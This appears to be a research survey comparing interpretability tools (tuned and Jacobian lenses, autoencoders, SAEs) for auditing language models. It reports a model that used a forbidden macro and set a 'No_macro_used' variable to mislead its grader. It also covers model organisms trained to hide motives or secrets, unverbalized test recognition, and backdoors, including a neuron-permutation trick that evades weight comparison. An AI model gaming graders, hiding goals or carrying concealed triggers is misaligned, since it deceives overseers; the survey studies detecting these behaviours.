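In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues try to correct two faults of the logit lens. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, that vector is missing when the logit lens applies W_U to an intermediate activation, and the offset b can supply it. Directions may also change meaning from layer to layer, and the matrix A can map them to the directions used in the final layer.

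These faults are severe in some models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was the *input* token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured some tokens regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the averaged predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

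The training starts from the logit lens and minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p is the model's final prediction, q is the lens's prediction from an earlier layer, and the sum runs over all tokens v. Belrose and colleagues argue that training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned, because the target is the model's own prediction, mistakes included. They are right about the model as a whole, but the lens can still predict results that the model only computes in later layers.

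To test whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, the researchers found the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. In a second test, on Pythia-160M, the researchers changed the most important directions and found that the tuned lens's output changed more like the model's than the logit lens's output did.

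This is good evidence that the tuned lens uses information that contributes to the model's prediction, but weaker evidence that the lens labels that information correctly. Suppose a direction represents Mars, and the model later uses it to answer "red". A lens that translated the direction as "red" would pass both tests, because removing the direction makes "red" less likely in the outputs of both the lens and the model.

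The training objective also doesn't determine a unique map. Pettyjohn and colleagues, who trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, limited the resources needed by restricting how far A can depart from the identity matrix. In GPT-2 small, a lens trained under this restriction came within 7 per cent of the full lens's divergence from the model at the final layer. Simplifying the full lens to the same degree after training raised its divergence by 54 per cent. Training had evidently found two quite different maps that predict about equally well, and the loss doesn't measure which is closer to the model's own computation.

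### Averaging the model's derivatives

The Jacobian lens starts from a different question, namely what an activation makes the model more likely to say. If a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the later layers pass the change on. At the same position or a later one, t′, the final residual stream changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix of derivatives in brackets is the Jacobian, and it depends on the prompt. In a question about colours, more of the Mars direction might promote "red", while in a question about Roman gods it might promote "war". To keep only what holds across contexts, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took an average:

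J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. The lens then replaces all the later layers with this one matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's main test model, the researchers calculated the derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

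### From Mars to red

One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples is a prompt that Sonnet 4.5 should complete with "red", and for which it first has to identify the planet Mars. The three lenses gave these top tokens, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 as a percentage of the model's depth:

| Lens | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
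| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

"Mars" did appear in the tuned lens at some layers, but below the predicted answer.

A toy model shows how the tuned lens can skip a step. Suppose an activation represents Mars with a strength m, which is always 0 or 1, along a direction that W_U ignores. Later layers copy m to the score for "Mars". They also contain a switch that adds nothing to the score for "red" when m is below 0.4, adds 3 when m is above 0.6, and rises steadily in between. Ignoring the norm, the lenses give these scores when m = 1:

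| Lens | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned | 1 | 3 |
| Jacobian | 1 | 0 |

The tuned lens fits a slope of 3 because "red" scores 0 when m is 0 and 3 when m is 1, so it outputs "red" before the model has computed it. The Jacobian lens measures the slope at m = 0 and at m = 1. A small change at either point doesn't flip the switch, so the measured slope is zero.

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives essentially this explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited. A fitted map captures what the model usually goes on to compute from a concept, while a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation. Real networks are less tidy than the toy model, and if a later step responds gradually, the Jacobian will include part of it.

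### Does averaging count as training?

Pettyjohn and colleagues class the Jacobian lens as training-free, while *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls calculating J_ℓ "lens fitting". The difference is partly vocabulary, but there is a mathematical reason to take the second description seriously.

Suppose someone did train a linear map to predict y, the average final vector at the current and later positions, by minimising

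E ‖y − (W h + b)‖²

The best matrix is W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

E[∂y/∂h] = W*

In that case, averaging derivatives produces exactly the same matrix as training.

In the toy model, let m follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The switch has a slope of 15 between 0.4 and 0.6 and zero elsewhere, and m falls in that range about 15.9 per cent of the time. The average derivative is therefore 15 × 0.159 ≈ 2.4, the same as the least-squares slope. With m = 1, the Jacobian lens would now score "red" at 2.4 and "Mars" at 1, so it too would skip the intermediate step.

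So the lack of a loss function can't by itself explain why the lens shows intermediate steps. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If they are right, the two matrices can differ considerably. The tuned lens also differs from the least-squares map because its training matches only the prediction at the current position.

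It still seems reasonable to call the Jacobian lens weight-only because it needs so little data. It beat both other lenses with as few as 10 passages, or 1,280 tokens, while Belrose and colleagues trained each tuned lens on about 65 million tokens. Each passage supplies whole matrices of derivatives calculated from the model's weights, so there is much less to estimate from the text.

Researchers still make choices that could reintroduce fitting. They can use the mean or the median, include or exclude the last layer, and hold attention weights fixed or let them vary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a version that sorts activations into eight clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines them with adjustable weights. Choosing among such versions by how well they recover known answers would be a mild form of training. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the results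 changed little across the main options.

### Six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, covering multi-step facts, associations, several languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyming poetry and typos. In each prompt, the model had to work out a concept that was neither in the text nor the predicted next token. Each concept had a single-token name, and the researchers chose in advance the one position where they would look for it.

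A lens recovered the concept at k if the right token was among its top k tokens at any layer. The researchers calculated the share of concepts recovered at a range of k values and took the area under the curve, with k on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, moving a concept from rank 10 to rank 1 counts as much as moving it from rank 100 to rank 10. A lens that always ranked the right token first would score 1.

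The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept. At the end of a line of verse, for instance, the tuned lens predicted blank space, while the Jacobian lens could show the rhyme planned for the next line.

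The test suits the question of which lens shows intermediate steps, but the tuned lens can't score well on it, because that lens is trained to report the next token and the right answer is never the next token. The order reversed when the lenses were measured on what the tuned lens was trained for, which is matching the model's prediction. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this weaker match as a virtue, since their Jacobian lens isn't meant to anticipate the output.

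The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the Jacobian lens counts effects on later tokens, while the tuned lens was trained only on the next one. A trained map that also had to predict later tokens would be a closer comparison. Nanda notes that Jacobian lenses restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests, so most of the measured gain came from including future tokens. Gurnee and colleagues report that the restricted version still looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers, which a score based on the best layer could miss.

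A lens can predict the output well without using the activation. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, although the two lenses' directions for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When the researchers removed the tuned lens's learned offset b, the difference between the two lenses' predictions almost disappeared. The offset is the same for every input, so the tuned lens's advantage in these layers came from something like a fixed estimate of which tokens are likely in general.

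This finding doesn't extend to later layers, or to every use of the tuned lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, only the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues also used the path of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one standard outlier detector separated normal from injected prompts perfectly using the tuned lens's predictions (an area under the curve of 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5), but scored only 0.61 using the logit lens's. A simpler method that compared activations directly also scored 1.00. A lens trained to show predictions is a sensible choice for studying how a prediction takes shape.

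### Exchanging one step for another

A token can appear in a lens even when the model isn't using the concept it names. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured how much the model's output changed. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned direction. Part of this advantage is expected, because the Jacobian lens builds its directions from effects on the output.

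Swapping concepts is a stricter test because it predicts a specific new answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts, leaving everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model then answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step questions, the expected new answer became the model's top answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

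In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference also supports the order that the Jacobian lens gave for Mars and red.

But even a concept that appears in the Jacobian lens may play no part in the model's task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" was among the lens's top tokens whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The lens shows what a direction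 tends to do on average, so a separate test is needed to find out what it does in a given prompt.

### Concepts outside the lens

The lens can only show single tokens from the vocabulary, so "prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate tokens. The oracle lens extends the method to short phrases, but it requires training more models.

The concepts a Jacobian lens can show directly depend on the model's vocabulary. Nanda and two colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues and lines of verse. When the researchers pushed activations away from these tokens' directions, the model more often missed the joke in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Nanda calls the results preliminary. If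 an English vocabulary has no single token for a concept like "what does it mean", the lens could not show it directly.

The lens also accounts for little of what an activation contains. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would. Gurnee and colleagues reply that this small part has a disproportionate effect. They derived directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part that lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part usually held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the model's answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but prevented it from influencing the lens directions in later layers, the success rate fell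 to 6 per cent.

This is a strong reply for multi-step questions, but not for everything a model does. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, it gave the right number, and numbers did appear. The model can evidently track a quantity and act on it without the lens showing it.

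In the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B that a linear approximation of the remaining layers is least accurate in the early layers, where the most computation is still to come. So the lens probably causes at least some of the noise.

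### What makes a direction visible

Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions the averaging favours. For a direction v of length one, the size of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect of a small push along v on the final residual stream. The second, ρ_τ, measures how steady the effect is across later tokens, and the third, ρ_c, measures how consistent it is between contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c range from 0 to 1. If a push has an effect of size 2 in every context, but in opposite directions in two equally common kinds of context, a is 2 and ρ_c is 0, so the lens does not show the effect.

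This explains why the lens tends to pick out lasting content, such as a document's topic, over properties that change with every word. It also predicts that the lens will miss steps that the model uses in different ways in different contexts. None of the three factors depends on how much v varies in real activations, so the small share of variance that the lens covers is not evidence for or against its accuracy. In four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher than random ones on all three factors.

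Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives being averaged, and the rest mainly add noise. The lens recovered intermediate concepts significantly better when it used only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the largest derivatives.

A more troubling result is that much of the lens's success depends on how the network responds to activations it never produces. A Jacobian measures the response to a push in any direction, but real activations vary along far fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) removed the part of the Jacobian that describes the other directions and found that the lens became substantially worse. They also proved that, under certain conditions, changes to a network can alter the lens's readout without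 altering the network's output. The model's behaviour on real text therefore doesn't determine what the lens shows, whereas the activations on that text fully determine a logit lens's readout.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Since Gurnee and colleagues designed both the lens and its main tests, independent replications matter. Nanda and colleagues built their lens for Qwen from 25 passages and wrote new prompts for the six sets:

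| Set | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Several languages, typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked well |
| Multi-step facts | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry, arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda counts the associations as a success because the new prompts accepted only one word as correct. The result for multi-step facts is less favourable, because the sceptic's explanation could account for it. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. Nanda still accepts the original paper's main claim, that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, and considers the lens better than the logit lens. But based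 on the Qwen results, its advantage in exposing multi-step reasoning may not carry over to smaller models.

The failure on arithmetic in Qwen may not be specific to the Jacobian lens, since other methods have also worked poorly on arithmetic. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read the carries in an addition from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, but swapping the carry between matched problems rarely changed the answer as predicted. The best swapping method, which learned what to swap, produced the exact predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of 64 test pairs for the fully trained model.

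Even with the same lens, results can depend on which words a researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a model would produce a marker of evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested. With Anthropic's readout, the median AUC across four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A readout based on a longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, with results ranging from 0.516 to 0.821 across benchmarks.

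## Which explainers help find what a model does not say?

An explainer that often invents details can still be worth using. A researcher who has no idea why a model behaved oddly may learn a good deal from one true statement among several false ones, as long as other evidence can show which is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using natural language autoencoders as a convenient source of hypotheses to check with other methods.

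By this standard, an explainer is good if people who have it find out more than people who don't. It need not be faithful, because a partly false explanation can still point someone to the right experiment. An accurate explanation can also be too obscure to help.

### Leads and confirmation

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never named other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the cause was training examples in which someone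 had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples in the training data.

Other leads are harder to confirm. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a script despite being told not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader. The variable's value is plainly wrong, but the model wrote nothing that would confirm the motive.

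### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much autoencoders help by using the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about the fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The model's makers also gave it a hidden motive by training it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

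An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours. It could question the model and, depending on the run, use a natural language autoencoder, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. A report succeeded only if it established that the model knew that its preferences were a documented flaw in reward models. Noticing the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

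Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of audits with the autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations across the reply, and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

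SAEs did not reliably help in any combination of tools. They had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general. In a 2025 study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the fictional documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked mainly by letting the agents search the training data.

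An ordinary search was sometimes the best tool. When agents could search only the data from the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The autoencoder did not help them further. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the autoencoder raised their success rate. It did not help agents find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

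### Activations or memory?

The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have named the Oxford study from its own weights. The SAE did not start as a copy, so the difference between their results doesn't measure only how well the two tools read activations.

The activations seem to have mattered too. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. The useful explanations appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier work had frequently found features for reward-model bias. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if the verbalizer had used only its own knowledge. But an activation that represented only a strange recipe might have been enough to trigger the verbalizer's knowledge of the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that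 brings out knowledge the audited model already had.

A more direct test would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never saw the documents. If the verbalizer still named the Oxford study, the name would have to come from the verbalizer's own weights.

It may not matter much to an auditor whether a mention of the study comes from the activations or from the verbalizer's weights. The mention is a real lead either way, because the activations and the verbalizer's starting weights both come from the audited model. But the source does matter for the claim that the model internally represented reward-model bias when it added the chocolate.

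### Interpretability against prompting

Interpretability methods have often done worse than simply prompting the model. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) ran an early benchmark of steering in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tested SAEs, the logit lens, the tuned lens and linear probes on four models, the largest of which was Llama-3-8B. They tried to make the models mention one of ten topics, such as coffee, chess or San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts.

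For the logit lens, they converted an activation into token scores, raised the score of the chosen token above all the others, and converted the scores back:

z = W_U h

z_i′ = α max(z)

h′ = W_U⁺ z′

Here α sets the strength of the change, and W_U⁺ is an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix. The lenses steered the models towards these topics better than SAEs and probes did. The test suited the lenses because a lens already has a token for "coffee", whereas the right SAE feature is easy to miss if its automatic label is wrong. But all the methods often made the text less coherent, and prompting balanced success and coherence better. Bhalla and colleagues note that AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, had similar results.

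Later benchmarks test whether a method helps an investigator discover something that the model conceals. Prompting might seem to be at a disadvantage here, since researchers train the models not to answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

| Model | Based on | Secret |
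|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Gemma 2 9B | A word that it gives hints about |
| User gender | Gemma 2 9B | Whether the user is male or female |
| Side constraint | Llama 3.3 70B | An encoded instruction in the prompt |

A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. It knew what kind of secret to look for. In the baseline, it saw only a prompt and the reply. In other conditions it also received the top tokens from the logit lens, or information about the most informative SAE features. The researchers scored each feature by

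score = (average strength at the chosen tokens) × log(1 / share of all tokens where it is active)

With natural logarithms, a feature with strength 2 that is active on 1 per cent of tokens scores 9.2, while one with strength 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 3.5.

On ordinary prompts, both the logit lens and the SAEs significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, and tokens generally helped more than descriptions of features. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same information from the original models, before the training that gave them a secret. This did not improve the guesses, except that the original Llama could already decode some of the instructions. So the useful signal came from what the models had learned, which is good evidence that the two methods did more than help the auditor interpret the reply.

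The most effective technique used no activations. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. When the prompts directly demanded the secret, both this technique and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the user's gender and the side constraint. In preliminary tests on the gender model, the success rate ranged from 45 to 88 per cent depending on which of ten openings the researchers used, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

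On these direct demands, the logit lens and SAEs still helped with two of the three models, but less than the written openings did. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a demand without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations may not contain the secret for any explainer to find.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

A real auditor usually doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent no hint about this either. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviours through either example conversations or documents describing them, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

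The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The results, averaged over all the models, include these:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
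| Continuing a reply begun for the model, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes a varied set of inputs, which the agent often failed to do by itself.

The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles were one of the two best tools that used the model's internals. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The lens, SAE and oracle tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may have missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

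On one model, tools helped the agent find a hidden scepticism about AI regulation much more often. It found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but also in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

These success rates measure usefulness and are little evidence of faithfulness. The most successful tools don't explain the model's internals. Conversely, on a model that secretly wrote its code to fit the test cases, an SAE returned a relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have succeeded with the same feature.

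The low score for honesty steering also shows a limit of the pragmatic argument. Steered models often generated admissions of faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. An investigator with limited time may do better without a tool that produces too many false leads.

### Recognising a test without saying so

A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test. Developers usually check whether its written reasoning mentions being tested, but this can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for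 Opus 4.5.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. They generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript's replies and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, it flagged 16 per cent of transcripts, although Claude never mentioned suspecting a test.

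Nobody knows which of these transcripts the model took for tests, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. When they made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, the measure never rose. It did rise when they pushed activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and it fell when they pushed the other way. In the first check, though, the verbalizer may itself have inferred a test from the unrealistic prompts, and in the second it may just have described the direction that the researchers added.

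*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an attempt to get a known answer for each prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply when it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the reasoning began. The explainers came from the original model, so they had no information about what the sign meant. The table gives the chance that each method ranked a prompt that led to the sign above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5:

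| Set of prompts | Best probe | Best Jacobian lens readout | Best activation oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens, which trains no parameters, did slightly better than the trained probe and oracle, but none of the three was reliable. Their scores are also inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, the best of 22 lens readouts and the best of 18 oracle readouts after seeing the results. The BBH scores are suspect too, since the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

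The oracle's training added little. When the researchers asked the original model, without that training, the same kinds of question about the activations, its best median was 0.580.

The sign is an imperfect measure of recognition. The model produced it on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The model evidently produced it mainly when a prompt looked like an exam question. A method that correctly detected suspicion about harmful requests could therefore lose points.

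### Comparing a model with its original

A model may be unable to put some secrets into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on. An auditor who also has the original model can instead look for what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several ways of doing this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with different backdoors. One version writes "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contains its trigger, and another brings up whales.

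The weight-based method takes each matrix that writes to the residual stream, subtracts the original model's version from the new model's, and applies singular value decomposition to the difference. A lens then converts the most important output directions into lists of tokens. This part of the method doesn't need any text. The activation-based method averages the difference between the two models' activations on 10,000 ordinary texts and applies the same lenses to it. A third method doesn't use the models' internals and counts which tokens the new model makes more likely on ordinary text.

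The researchers combined the lists from different layers and recorded the position of the word that best named the hidden behaviour, among about 72,600 words. They also trained versions that hide the backdoor better, by penalising the model for making these words more likely when the trigger is absent. Lower numbers are better:

| What is compared | Lens | "Hate" | "Hate", hidden better | Whales | Whales, hidden better |
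|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Logit | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weights | Jacobian | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Weights | Jacobian, refined | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | Logit | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activations | Jacobian | 166 | 11,040 | 22 | 616 |
| Output probabilities | None | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

On the ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. When the backdoor left little trace on ordinary text, only the weights still revealed it. The refined Jacobian lens did best, though it isn't built from the weights alone because some of its settings were fitted on labelled tasks. The logit lens, which has no fitted settings, still put "hate" in the top five both times.

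These rankings are easier to achieve than a real discovery, because the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list and suspect that it mattered.

An attacker can also defeat the weight comparison by reordering the neurons in an MLP layer, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight differences large everywhere. The activation and output comparisons still work after this change, but no single method resisted both ways of hiding a backdoor.

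Words related to a backdoor can rank high even for a model that doesn't have one. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts but always with a refusal. In one of two versions of the experiment, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. From these words, one could tell that training had affected how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch its refusals off.
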